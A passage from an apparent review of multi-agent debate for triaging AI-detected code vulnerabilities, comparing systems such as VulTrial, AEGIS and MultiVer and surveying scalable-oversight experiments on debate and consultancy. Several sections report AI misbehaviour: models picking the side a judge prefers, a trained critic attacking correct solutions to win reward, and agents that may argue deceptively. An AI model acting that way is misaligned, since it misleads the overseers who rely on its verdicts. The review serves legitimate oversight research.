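| VulTrial, GPT-4o, tuned moderator | 96 | 154 | 134 | 51 | 45 |
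| AEGIS, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 122 | 97 | 153 | 63 | 59 |

With GPT-4o, VulTrial got 41 more pairs right than the single agent and 37 more than GPTLens, which Widyasari and colleagues report as improvements of 102% and 84%. But VulTrial also reversed the labels on 21 more pairs than the single agent. The single agent cleared most functions, whereas VulTrial flagged more than half. A system that flags about half of the functions is more likely to give the two versions in a pair different labels, whether correct or reversed.

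After subtracting reversed pairs from correct ones, VulTrial still leads with 31, compared with 11 for the single agent and 16 for the other system. If a system were only guessing, the difference between its correct and reversed pairs would typically be about the square root of their total. For VulTrial that is √131, or about 11, so a difference of 31 is unlikely to be luck. Its lead of 20 over the single agent is less certain, because chance could easily shift that gap by about 14.

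GPTLens may also be a weak baseline here. Its critic gave a median score of 6.75 with GPT-4o, well above the threshold of 5, so the system flagged most functions. A higher threshold might have improved its result.

Subtracting reversed pairs from correct ones also changes one of the paper's conclusions about cost. Widyasari and colleagues point out that VulTrial with GPT-3.5 got 68 pairs right, against 40 for a single GPT-4o agent, and cost slightly less for the whole test ($7.46 against $8.10). But VulTrial also reversed 62 pairs, which leaves it with a net score of 6, against 11 for the single agent. On this measure, the better model was at least as good a use of the money as debate.

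### What each role contributes

Widyasari and colleagues also tested which of VulTrial's agents mattered by removing agents from the best version, in which they had fine-tuned the moderator on 50 pairs of functions.

Removing the code author from VulTrial reduced correct pairs from 96 to 63 and raised pairs with both versions flagged from 154 to 277. The number of correct pairs minus reversed pairs fell from 45 to 20. The code author is VulTrial's optimistic agent, so these results are the paper's most direct evidence that an opposing argument helps. The code author mainly stopped the review board from accepting nearly everything the security researcher proposed.

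A neutral arbiter also seems to matter. When the researchers removed the moderator and the review board and let the code author decide, the system flagged both versions as vulnerable in 407 of the 435 pairs. They counted a function as vulnerable if the code author accepted even one weakness, which it nearly always did despite being instructed to defend the code.

Removing only the moderator appears to hurt performance even more than removing the code author, leaving 32 correct pairs. This would be surprising, because the review board reads both sides' full arguments anyway. But the paper reports the same four percentages for a different experiment, in which the security researcher, code author and moderator were all fine-tuned. One of the two rows may be a copying error, so the moderator's importance is uncertain.

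Making the code author more combative didn't help. Before tuning, it accepted about two weaknesses for every one it refuted. Widyasari and colleagues then tuned it on examples written with knowledge of the right answers, after which it refuted four for every one it accepted. With the tuned code author, the system cleared both versions in 314 pairs and got 52 pairs right, down from 81. In terms of the earlier Bayesian example, the tuned code author refuted more false findings but also many more real ones.

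These experiments don't separate the effect of opposition from the effect of extra computation. Running VulTrial with GPT-4o cost about $32, four times as much as the single agent. For the same money, the single agent could have labelled each function about four times and taken a vote. Researchers outside security have made this comparison, but Widyasari and colleagues did not. When they removed the code author, VulTrial lost both an opponent and a second reading of the code. They didn't test replacing the code author with a second reviewer that had no side to defend.

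### When another round helps

VulTrial did best with a single round. With the tuned moderator, it got 96 pairs right after one round, 87 after two and 81 after three.

In the transcripts, the security researcher and the code author moved towards each other's positions. In about 31% of cases, the security researcher dropped a weakness after the code author disputed it. The code author accepted 1.7 weaknesses for each one it refuted in the first round, and 3 in the third. The review board overruled some of the refutations, but it increasingly flagged both versions. In the extra rounds, the agents saw each other's arguments but no additional code.

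With GPT-4o, MAVUL judged 7 of 200 pairs correctly after one round, 20 after two and 35 after three. The analyst works alone in the first round, so this comparison partly measures what the architect adds. The analyst can also look up new code between rounds. When Li and colleagues removed this access but kept the architect, the number of correct pairs fell from 35 to 18.

In one of their cases, the analyst cleared a function that copies data into a buffer, partly because the code compared two lengths before copying. The architect pointed out that the comparison was an `assert`, a check that developers can switch off in the released version of a program, and that nothing compared the length with the size of the destination. The analyst looked at the function again in the second round and found the overflow. A neutral reviewer was enough in this case because it pointed to a line that the analyst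 could check.

Removing the architect also removes the analyst's later attempts, so MAVUL has the same problem as VulTrial. No experiment gave the analyst three attempts with a neutral instruction to look again.

### Right labels with wrong reasons

A system can flag a vulnerable function for a weakness the function doesn't have. Ordinary paired scoring counts this as correct, but a developer who relied on the explanation would fix the wrong thing. Li and colleagues therefore had their evaluation judge compare each explanation with the official description of the vulnerability and with the patch.

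Before this check, MAVUL had 48 correct pairs out of 200, VulTrial 44 and GPTLens 12. Going by the error rates that Li and colleagues report, 29 of MAVUL's correct pairs failed the check, as did 39 of VulTrial's and 11 of GPTLens's. The check also turned some wrong pairs into correct ones, because flagging a repaired function no longer counted as an error if the system named a different weakness. The final totals were 35 for MAVUL, 27 for GPTLens and 16 for VulTrial, so GPTLens moved ahead of VulTrial.

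The judge marked MAVUL as naming the known vulnerability in 23% of the vulnerable functions, but also in 39% of the repaired ones. This is odd because the two versions are nearly identical and MAVUL flagged the vulnerable ones more often. The judge may have applied a stricter standard to vulnerable functions. Li and colleagues checked the judge's decisions on 50 pairs by hand and put its accuracy above 95%, but the discrepancy makes the exact totals doubtful.

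The check matters for debate because the ordinary scores don't show whether VulTrial's review board often reaches the right label after accepting the wrong accusation. If it does, the argument has not served its purpose of leading the arbiter to a decisive fact.

### Arguments tied to a trace of the code

Fang and colleagues think that debates like VulTrial's fail because their agents see only one function and so have too little evidence. AEGIS requires both arguments to use only evidence from the same trace.

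AEGIS got 122 pairs correct, or 28%, which was a record for PrimeVul when Fang and colleagues published. This result is not directly comparable with VulTrial's, because AEGIS ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and the VulTrial results come from the earlier paper with GPT-4o. The record also depends on how many suspicious lines AEGIS follows up per function. Fang and colleagues tried between one and ten, and two gave the best result. Three gave 112 correct pairs and ten gave 93. They made this comparison on the test set, so 122 probably overstates how well AEGIS would do on new pairs.

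They then removed parts of the reasoning while keeping the traces the same:

| AEGIS version | Correct | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 122 | 50.3% | 36.8% | 59 |
| No audit | 94 | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35 |
| No two-sided argument | 57 | 19.3% | 13.3% | 26 |

The two-sided argument seems to make the biggest difference, but it mainly changed how often AEGIS flagged a function. A flag was about as likely to be correct with the argument (58% precision) as without it (59%). Fang and colleagues explain that a verifier that doesn't argue both sides writes looser justifications, and the auditor then rejects most of them. Arguing both sides also takes more steps than going straight to a verdict, so part of the gain could come from the longer reasoning.

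The audit results provide measured values for the two refutation rates in the Bayesian example. Before the audit, the verifier had flagged 300 vulnerable functions and 265 repaired ones. The auditor overturned 81 of the flags on vulnerable functions (27%) and 105 of those on repaired functions (40%). A real finding therefore survived the audit 73% of the time and a false one 60% of the time, so surviving has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, compared with 3 for the hypothetical agent in the example.

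In one example from the paper, the audit worked as intended. The verifier had flagged an image-processing program because a formatted command might overflow its buffer. The trace showed that the program passed a size limit to the formatting function, and nothing in the trace suggested that the limit could fail. The auditor therefore reversed the finding as speculative.

In many of the wrong vetoes, the vulnerability was a missing check. The largest groups were writes and reads outside a buffer and uses of a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. A trace records only the code that exists, so the verifier can't cite the line where a check should have been. When the verifier correctly inferred a flaw from a missing check, the auditor tended to reject the inference as speculation. A rule that every claim must cite a line therefore favours the optimistic agent, which can cite the check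 if there is one.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the evidence matters more than the form of the argument. They support this by showing that the traces covered far more of the lines that developers later changed (71% for the top suspicious line, against 16% without a trace). That is a good reason to expect better verdicts, but their reasoning experiments always included the traces, so they don't show how the same two-sided argument would perform without them.

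### A verifier that filters several experts

*Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (Wang, 2026) tested a system in which three expert agents examined each function separately and a verifier checked their reports. The 132 vulnerable and 130 repaired functions averaged under 40 lines and came from Juliet, a collection of artificial examples from the US standards agency NIST.

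| Method | Precision | Recall | Repaired functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 50.4% | 100% | 130 of 130 |
| Single expert | 55.5% | 100% | 106 of 130 |
| Three experts | 52.6% | 100% | 119 of 130 |
| Three experts and verifier | 62.9% | 100% | 78 of 130 |

Cppcheck, a conventional static analyser, scored exactly the same as flagging everything would. Without the verifier, the three experts scored only about two points higher, which was worse than a single expert. The verifier corrected 41 labels without making any correct label wrong, which raised precision by 10.3 points. Even with this improvement, the whole system flagged 60% of the repaired functions.

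If those rates held for a queue of 1,000 findings with 50 real ones, the system would accept all 50 along with 570 false ones, for a precision of 8%. The rates may not hold, because false reports differ from repaired functions and real software is harder to analyze than Juliet's test cases. Wang expects the system to miss vulnerabilities in more complex code.

Although Wang calls the verifier adversarial, it has no assigned side. Wang instructs it to look for contradictions between the reports, claims that the code doesn't support and flaws that all three experts missed. Its verdict then replaces theirs, so it both criticizes and decides, as in GPTLens. It runs on Qwen3-8B, while the experts all use DeepSeek-V3. The improvement could come from the critical instructions, the different model or another look at the code. Wang didn't test a neutral fourth reviewer, or the verifier with only one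 expert.

The results vary with the type of weakness. The system flagged only one of nine functions with repaired null-pointer bugs as still vulnerable, but it flagged all 25 repaired functions in three other categories, including use of memory after the program has released it. The paper's appendix gives different rates for some categories, so the details are uncertain. Wang attributes the variation to the repairs, since some add an explicit check while others change the order of operations and leave the code looking much the same. This fits the pattern in AEGIS's wrong vetoes. In both systems, agents were better at recognising a check that was present than at reasoning about a missing one.

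### Accepting a finding if any agent does

Adding agents can also reduce precision. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) runs four agents in parallel to examine security, correctness, performance and style. It flags a function if either the security agent or the correctness agent raises a warning. No agent argues against these warnings. The system used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025 that is much newer than GPT-4o.

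On 100 vulnerable and 102 repaired Python functions, MultiVer had a recall of 82.7% but also flagged 85% of the repaired functions. Its precision was 48.8%, slightly below the 49.5% it would have had by flagging every function. The likelihood ratio of a warning was therefore just under 1, so warnings did not help distinguish vulnerable functions from repaired ones.

Rajan argues that this is a reasonable trade for a security audit because missing a vulnerability is worse than reading a false report. But this would hold only if MultiVer cleared safe functions more often than vulnerable ones, which it didn't do here. An auditor with Rajan's preference could instead read every function, find the remaining 17% of vulnerabilities and save the $0.46 that MultiVer costs per function.

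A weighted vote among the same agents flagged code less often. It found 37.7% of the vulnerabilities and flagged 35.3% of the repaired functions, which is only slightly better than chance. The agents still couldn't reliably tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones. Rajan's explanation is that they recognise a dangerous operation but overlook the check that makes it safe. Rajan didn't test an optimistic agent, whose job would be to find that check.

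Rajan also reports a detection rate of 91.7% on SecurityEval, a set of 121 vulnerable samples. The set has no safe code, so flagging everything would have scored 100%.

### Newer results

A stronger model doesn't by itself solve the paired problem. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score*, from September 2026, reports that the models it tested on PrimeVul got between 7% and 18% of pairs right, with a small 8-billion-parameter model reaching 17%. It also finds that the ranking of the leading models changes from study to study. According to the paper, with one exception, no result without fine-tuning exceeds about 22% on any published set of pairs, though this leaves out AEGIS's 28%.

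The exception is a multi-agent system by Wang and Huang, also from 2026, which got 64% of the same 435 PrimeVul pairs right. It begins by writing a contract for the code, a statement of how the code should behave. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* notes that no single model given only the function comes close to that score.

If the result holds up, the gain is far larger than what VulTrial or AEGIS got from opposing arguments. A contract could help with the errors that recur in the other systems. If the agents have written down that a length must not exceed 256, for example, a missing comparison clearly breaks a stated rule, and an auditor has less reason to dismiss it as speculation. But the 64% is evidence for debate only if the same agents, with the same contract and computation, do worse when none of them has to argue against the others.

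## Assigned sides compared with sides the agents choose

A team designing a debate has to decide how firmly to hold each agent to a position. It can tell an agent to defend a fixed side, choose a side and then defend it, or start with a view and change it if the other agent's argument is better. VulTrial's code author has to defend the code but may concede, while MAVUL's architect has no side.

| Instruction | Gain | Risk |
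|---|---|---|
| Defend a fixed side | Every finding gets an argument for it and an argument against it | One agent always argues for the wrong verdict |
| Choose a side and defend it | The choice itself is evidence | Both agents may choose the same side, leaving no opposition |
| Revise the side | The agents can settle a dispute that the arbiter could not | The agents may agree on an error |

### Why a chosen side carries information

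The side an agent argues can be evidence about whether a finding is real only if the agent chose that side. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the agent chooses correctly. Suppose an agent chooses "real" for 84% of real findings and 16% of false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5.25. If one finding in five is real, a choice of "real" raises the probability that the finding is real from 20% to 57% before the arbiter has read any of the argument. A choice of "false" lowers it from 20% to just under 5%.

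An arbiter running on the same model would gain less from this, since it would probably have leaned the same way by itself.

Experiments on consultancy usually remove this information deliberately. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made the consultant argue for the wrong answer exactly half the time. The arbiter then starts from even odds, as it does in a debate, so its accuracy under the two methods can be compared fairly. This makes sense in an experiment, but someone who wanted the right answer would have little reason to make a knowledgeable agent defend a randomly chosen one.

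Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the consultant agent choose its side. In training, the agent picks a side and justifies it, a non-expert estimates how likely that side is to be right, and the estimate becomes the agent's reward. After training, the agent's chosen side is the final answer. Roger had in mind agents that might be trying to deceive people. If the truth is easier to argue convincingly than the falsehood, even a deceptive agent earns more by choosing the truth. But a deceptive agent loses no reward by choosing the falsehood if the two are equally convincing, so in that case the method doesn't prevent deception.

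Roger also describes a case in which open consultancy beats debate because the non-expert's reactions are noisy. Arguments for the right answer score 0.1 on average and arguments for the wrong one score −0.1, but individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. In a debate, the right side gets the higher score only about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, an agent that can't predict the noise does best by always choosing the side with the higher average, which is always the right one.

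This assumes that an argument is equally convincing with or without a reply. A commenter on the post objected that a non-expert might accept separate proofs that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and would see the problem only by comparing them. Someone who replied accepted that debate would probably work better with very capable agents, because interactions between arguments often matter. A simpler limitation for security teams is that their agents have usually had no such training, so a chosen side is only as reliable as the model's own judgement of the finding.

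### Keeping an opponent

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared open consultancy with open debate. In open debate, one agent defends the answer it would give if asked directly, and its opponent must defend the other answer. The first agent's answer was right for 88% of reading questions, 84% of text questions on which the arbiter had the same information as the agents, and 71% of questions with images.

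Arbiters noticed the agent's wrong choices far more often when it faced an opponent, but they did slightly better without an opponent when the agent had chosen correctly. In open consultancy, they tended to follow the consultant whether it was right or wrong.

Whether an opponent is worth adding depends on how often the first agent is wrong. If the agent answers 84 questions in 100 correctly, an arbiter that always follows it will also get 84 right. If an opponent persuades the arbiter to reject a tenth of those correct answers, the arbiter loses about eight, and the opponent has to expose more than half of the 16 wrong answers to make up for them.

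For this comparison, Kenton and colleagues reused transcripts of debates with assigned sides and picked out the agents that happened to be defending their own answers. The arbiters could not tell which agents those were, so they could not use an agent's own choice of answer as evidence. The experiment therefore tests the value of having an opponent, but not of telling the arbiter which answer an agent believes.

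Elasky and colleagues let the critic reason about the answer before taking a stance. A commenter on their forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge*, objected that this was no longer an adversarial debate.

### Choosing the side the arbiter prefers

An agent's choice of side is evidence about a finding only if the agent picks the side it thinks is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that models often pick the side they expect the arbiter to like. They gave moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and treated each model's most common answer in five attempts as its belief. They dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145 of 300.

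The researchers then asked each model which side it wanted to defend, and described a judge likely to hold the opposite view, such as a vindictive person for a question about retribution. The models often abandoned their earlier answers, but rarely did so when the prompt didn't describe the judge. An agent sorting security reports could respond similarly to complaints about false alarms in its prompt, and it would then choose "false" more because of the prompt than because of the code.

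The models also debated the questions before a less capable judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and all four were more persuasive when defending what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its debates, whichever models were arguing. If it tended to share the debaters' opinions, a model defending its own belief was often defending the judge's too, and would have had an advantage even without better arguments. The questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether this added persuasiveness helps correct answers win.

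When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, however, it rated the ones written against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. An arbiter that takes a clear, detailed argument as a sign of sincerity could therefore be misled.

When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. In a security system with a fixed order, that advantage would go to the same side for every finding. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect of turn-taking on accuracy for questions with known answers, so the bias may be specific to matters of opinion or to that judge.

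### Agents that resist a false position

An agent told to defend a side may not defend it well. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (Rein, 2024) describes two small pilots in which non-programmers had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Language models argued for the right and wrong outputs. In one debate, GPT-4 Turbo admitted that its own answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it often refused to defend the wrong answer or switched to the right one. Refusals were less common on harder questions, but the agents defending the right answer made more mistakes.

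The human judges were right in eight of ten debates in each pilot. In consultancies, they were right in all ten in one pilot and nine of ten in the other. To Rein, the high consultancy scores suggest that the models lied too unconvincingly for the test to be valid, so he does not consider the result a failure of debate. Ten debates are also too few to settle much.

A model's reluctance to argue for its assigned side can make a debate look better than it is. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, warn against telling a model that its assigned answer is wrong, because it may then undermine its own case. If it conceded every time, the arbiter would always be right, but only because somebody already knew the answer and put it in the prompt.

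In triage, nobody can tell the optimistic agent whether the finding is real. It will resist its role only when it recognises the flaw itself, so a concession is useful evidence. VulTrial's code author agent conceded more often than it refuted, which may partly reflect this reluctance. When the agent can't tell whether the flaw is real, it has no reason to resist and can argue its assigned side fluently whether or not that side is right, and these are also the findings where the arbiter most needs help.

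Training can make fixed sides more dangerous. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes an experiment in which one agent proposed solutions to maths problems and a critic was rewarded for getting them rejected. The critic learned to attack correct solutions harshly, and a weak judge rejected more and more of them. As far as the update's authors know, no published experiment has trained language models to debate while letting them choose their position. Roger's argument about what training would do is therefore largely untested.

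### Letting the agents change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested the third instruction. Their method borrows from human mediation, in which a third party helps people resolve a dispute instead of ruling on it. Two consultants first answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasoning and then does the following:

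1. It lists every specific conflict between the two arguments and says which side is stronger on each.
2. It keeps its answer or adopts the other consultant's.
3. It writes out its reasoning again, with any corrections, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.

The consultants try to find the crux, the premise or step that their disagreement depends on. The exchange stops when they agree or after five turns. An arbiter then sees both final positions and may overrule them.

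A debate can end in three ways. In a "truth consensus", both consultants settle on the right answer. In an "agreement trap", the one that started with the right answer gives it up. In a "disagreement collapse", they still disagree after the last turn, and the arbiter has to choose.

Jiang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from three difficult benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in more than 100 subjects). They kept 620 cases in which the consultants disagreed and one was right. The arbiters were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the average percentage of correct verdicts.

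| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Fixed-side debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always follow the stronger consultant | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat fixed-side debate by 12.9 points on average and in 10 of the 12 combinations of benchmark, arbiter and consultants. But fixed-side debate did very poorly, given that one of the two answers was always right and choosing at random would have scored 50%. Arbiters did better when they read the consultants' separate arguments than when they watched them debate. Disagreement resolution also scored slightly below always trusting the stronger consultant, which needs no discussion if a team knows which model is stronger.

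In a second test, Jiang and colleagues addressed this last problem by removing questions until each consultant was right about half the time, so that always following one of them would score about 50%. Averaged over the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution scored about 59% and debate about 42%. The discussion in disagreement resolution therefore seems to help the consultants find the right answer.

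Discussion didn't help on every benchmark. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam where GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed, Claude's initial answers were right 64% of the time. After the discussion, the arbiters' verdicts were right only 38% of the time. Nearly all these discussions ended in agreement, so most of them must have ended in agreement traps.

### What the arbiter still does

The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the arbiter had little effect on the outcome. GPT-4o-mini, as arbiter, was instructed to check whether the shared reasoning was sound, but it accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers, even though the published scores imply that more than a third of those answers were wrong.

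Jiang and colleagues attribute the good outcomes to calibration, meaning that a consultant's confidence matches how often it is right. But their measurements suggest that the consultants were confident most of the time. The researchers counted "high" confidence as 75% and scored each rating by its squared distance from the outcome, so a "high" rating scores 0.06 for a right answer and 0.56 for a wrong one. The consultants averaged around 0.1 when right and 0.5 when wrong, about what they would get by giving similar confidence ratings in both cases. An arbiter therefore couldn't use their stated confidence to identify the agreement traps.

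Disagreement resolution also has an advantage only when the arbiter is weak. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest arbiter on each benchmark, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger arbiter can learn from the conflict. These differences are small and come from one pair of consultants, but they matter for security systems, where the arbiter is often as capable as the agents it judges.

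In this version of debate, each consultant chose its own answer and then had to keep defending it, so the comparison is between fixed and revisable sides, rather than assigned and revisable ones. The arbiter also read a full transcript of the debate, whereas in disagreement resolution it saw the final positions and whether they matched. Some of disagreement resolution's gain may come from this shorter, tidier material.

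Jiang and colleagues also assume that the consultants are honest and follow instructions, which limits how far the result applies to triage. Irving and colleagues, however, proposed debate for agents that might not be honest. A dishonest consultant could hold its position until the honest one gave in.

They also counted only cases in which the consultants disagreed and one was right. If a finding can only be real or false, one agent must be right whenever the two disagree, so the second condition excludes no further cases. The first condition matters more because both agents may start with the same wrong verdict. There is then no disagreement to resolve, but a fixed-side debate can still take place.

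### The image-parser finding under each instruction

In the image-parser example, the finding about `read_comment` is real because `make_thumbnail` lacks the length check that `open_image` makes.

With fixed sides, the pessimistic agent has to keep looking after its opponent points to `open_image`, so it finds `make_thumbnail`. If `make_thumbnail` also went through `open_image`, the finding would be false, but the pessimistic agent would still have to argue for it. It might claim that a plug-in could call `read_comment` directly, and an arbiter that couldn't check that claim might accept a false positive. If 5% of findings are real, the pessimistic agent has to argue for a false one in 19 cases out of 20. The optimistic agent can also mislead the arbiter, for example by persuading it that a real flaw is harmless because the thumbnail process has few privileges. Pipelines that order an agent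 to refute every finding risk dismissing real flaws this way.

If both agents choose their sides, they might each find the check in `open_image`, stop looking and choose "false". If the finding is real, this produces a false negative that neither agent argues against. How often this happens depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose there are 20 real findings and each agent misjudges 16% of them. On average, both would miss about 0.5 findings if their errors were independent, and 3.2 if they always missed the same ones. A confident report could also persuade both agents that a false finding is real.

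When agents can revise their sides, the pessimistic agent starts by calling the finding real, reads about the check in `open_image` and changes its verdict to "false". Conceding to a good argument is sensible, but here it ends the discussion one step before anyone finds `make_thumbnail`. The arbiter then receives a false negative that the agents agree on, and a weak arbiter would almost certainly accept it. In the version where the finding really is false, the same readiness to concede helps, because the pessimistic agent drops the case instead of inventing a plug-in.

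A team that mainly wants to avoid wasting developers' time therefore has some reason to let agents revise their views, while a team more worried about missing vulnerabilities has a reason to keep an agent arguing that the finding is real. A team can also combine the methods, as Roger suggests, by giving the arbiter of a debate the reasoning of an agent that chose its own side. For triage, each agent could record its own verdict before being assigned a side, and the arbiter could see both the verdicts and the debate. None of these experiments used security findings, so a team would have to test whether seeing the agents' own verdicts improves the arbiter's decisions or just leads it to follow their first impressions.

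## When an arbiter judges better after hearing a critic

An arbiter can reach a verdict alone, so a second agent's argument is worth adding only if it improves that verdict. Experiments since 2022 have produced conflicting results on this, and much of the conflict comes from differences in what the arbiters could see directly.

### Experiments with a hidden source text

The early studies mostly used QuALITY, a collection of difficult questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates in two experiments with human arbiters, and neither kind helped. Carro and colleagues, who review this history, describe these as short debates without full access to the information. A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let the debaters read the whole text but hid it from the arbiter, and debate did better than consultancy.

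Khan and colleagues repeated this design with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. Over three rounds, one argued for the right answer to a question about it and the other argued for a tempting wrong answer. The arbiter saw only the question, the two answers and the arguments. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told the arbiter to trust only those.

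| Arbiter | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story scored about 93%, so debate recovered roughly three fifths of the accuracy the AI arbiter lost by not reading it.

Khan and colleagues also made the agents more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one most likely to convince an arbiter. This made the arbiter less accurate in consultancies but more accurate in debates, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the added persuasiveness than its opponent did.

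Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers chose the consultant's answer at random, though such a consultant is a weak competitor. Carro and colleagues point out that debate did not consistently beat an arbiter that answered alone in the same experiments when no text was hidden. Debate could lower accuracy if the arbiter was much weaker than the agents or was the same model. The comparison with the arbiter alone is more useful for a security team, because that is the system a debate would replace, and it costs less to run.

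### What a security arbiter can see

A security arbiter can read the suspect function and check for itself whether a copy operation lacks a length check, but it can rarely read the whole repository. Whether an attacker can reach the function may depend on files the arbiter hasn't opened. Khan's arbiters similarly couldn't see the stories.

In the image-parser example, an arbiter that starts from `read_comment` benefits if an agent mentions `make_thumbnail`. Unlike Khan's arbiters, it can then open the file. If it can't access the files, a tool that confirms that quoted lines appear in the repository would give it some of the same protection as the marked quotations. But even a genuine quotation can mislead, as the length check in `open_image` would if the arbiter saw nothing else.

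Tests in which everyone sees only one function, like VulTrial's, therefore leave out the kind of help that worked best on QuALITY.

### Five pairs of models with nothing hidden

Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the arbiter sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. A strong model, the proposer, writes an answer and defends it. A critic, running on the same model, decides whether it agrees with the answer and argues for its decision. A weaker model then rules on whether the answer is correct. The consultancy version has no critic. The proposer's answer corresponds to a security finding, but the critic has no assigned side.

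The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, scored by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Verdicts were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "correct" verdicts and the F1 for "incorrect" verdicts. In the first pairing below, about 74% of the proposer's answers were right, so an arbiter that endorsed every answer would have had an accuracy of about 74% but a macro-F1 of only 42%.

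The last two columns give the share of the arbiter's correct verdicts where it had done some checking itself. Each range covers two versions of the experiment, one with later speeches and one without.

| Proposer and critic / arbiter | Task | Gain over consultancy | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
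| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the arbiter. The last two are indistinguishable from zero. The experiment was large enough to rule out a benefit of more than about three to five points for those pairings, but not a smaller one.

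### A critic that classifies better than the arbiter

To help, the critic must first be better than the arbiter at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings that gained nothing, one critic scored only 0.7 points higher than the arbiter working alone, and the other scored slightly lower.

Other measures of ability did not predict where debate would help. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, yet gained 14 points from hearing a critic. gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems but gained nothing. In all five pairings, checking an answer was easier for the stronger model than producing one, so that condition is not enough for debate to help either.

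In the three successful pairings, the arbiter's score after hearing the critic was within three points of the critic's own. If the arbiter can do about as well as the critic but not much better, a security team could make the critic the arbiter and save a step. Elasky and colleagues have a reason to keep the roles separate, because they study how a weaker supervisor can judge a stronger model that it may not be able to trust. A team that trusts its strongest model and worries only about honest mistakes needs another reason to give a weaker model the final decision.

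### An arbiter that checks the criticism

The arbiter also has to check the critic's objection. The gpt-oss arbiter often did its own checking when it heard only from the proposer, but much less often when it also heard from a critic. With a critic, it tended to summarise the agents' accounts and choose between them.

One programming problem required a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total size. The proposed program accepted some totals that no tree could have. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B arbiter ran through the sample inputs, ticked off each requirement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1. The arbiter rederived this minimum and tried an input that neither agent had tested, three nodes with a total of 3. The program returned a tree with a total of 5, and the arbiter correctly rejected the program.

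The gpt-oss arbiter missed a similar opportunity on another problem. The critic pointed out that the program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The arbiter produced a table that wrongly showed the program handling zero as a special case and printing the right value. The program had no such case, but the arbiter endorsed it with 99% confidence. The critic had identified the input that caused the failure but misstated what the program would print, so an arbiter that repeated the objection would also have got that detail wrong.

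Critics make up objections too. On the programming problems, between 3% and 11% of the critics' decisions were objections to correct programs, compared with less than 2% on the puzzles. In one case, the critic traced a program by hand, left out a line that reduced a counter, and concluded that the output was wrong. When the proposer pointed to the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues think an invented trace is easier to believe than an invented rule for a puzzle, because an arbiter that isn't running the program may not notice the error. An optimistic agent that traces data through a parser could make a similar mistake, so an arbiter with tools should run the code where it can.

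The checking rates come from another language model, Claude Opus, which read the transcripts and answered a fixed list of questions about them. No person has yet checked a sample of its answers. A fall from 82% to 16% is probably too large to result from labelling errors, but differences of ten points mean little because each rate for the programming problems is based on 51 to 89 verdicts.

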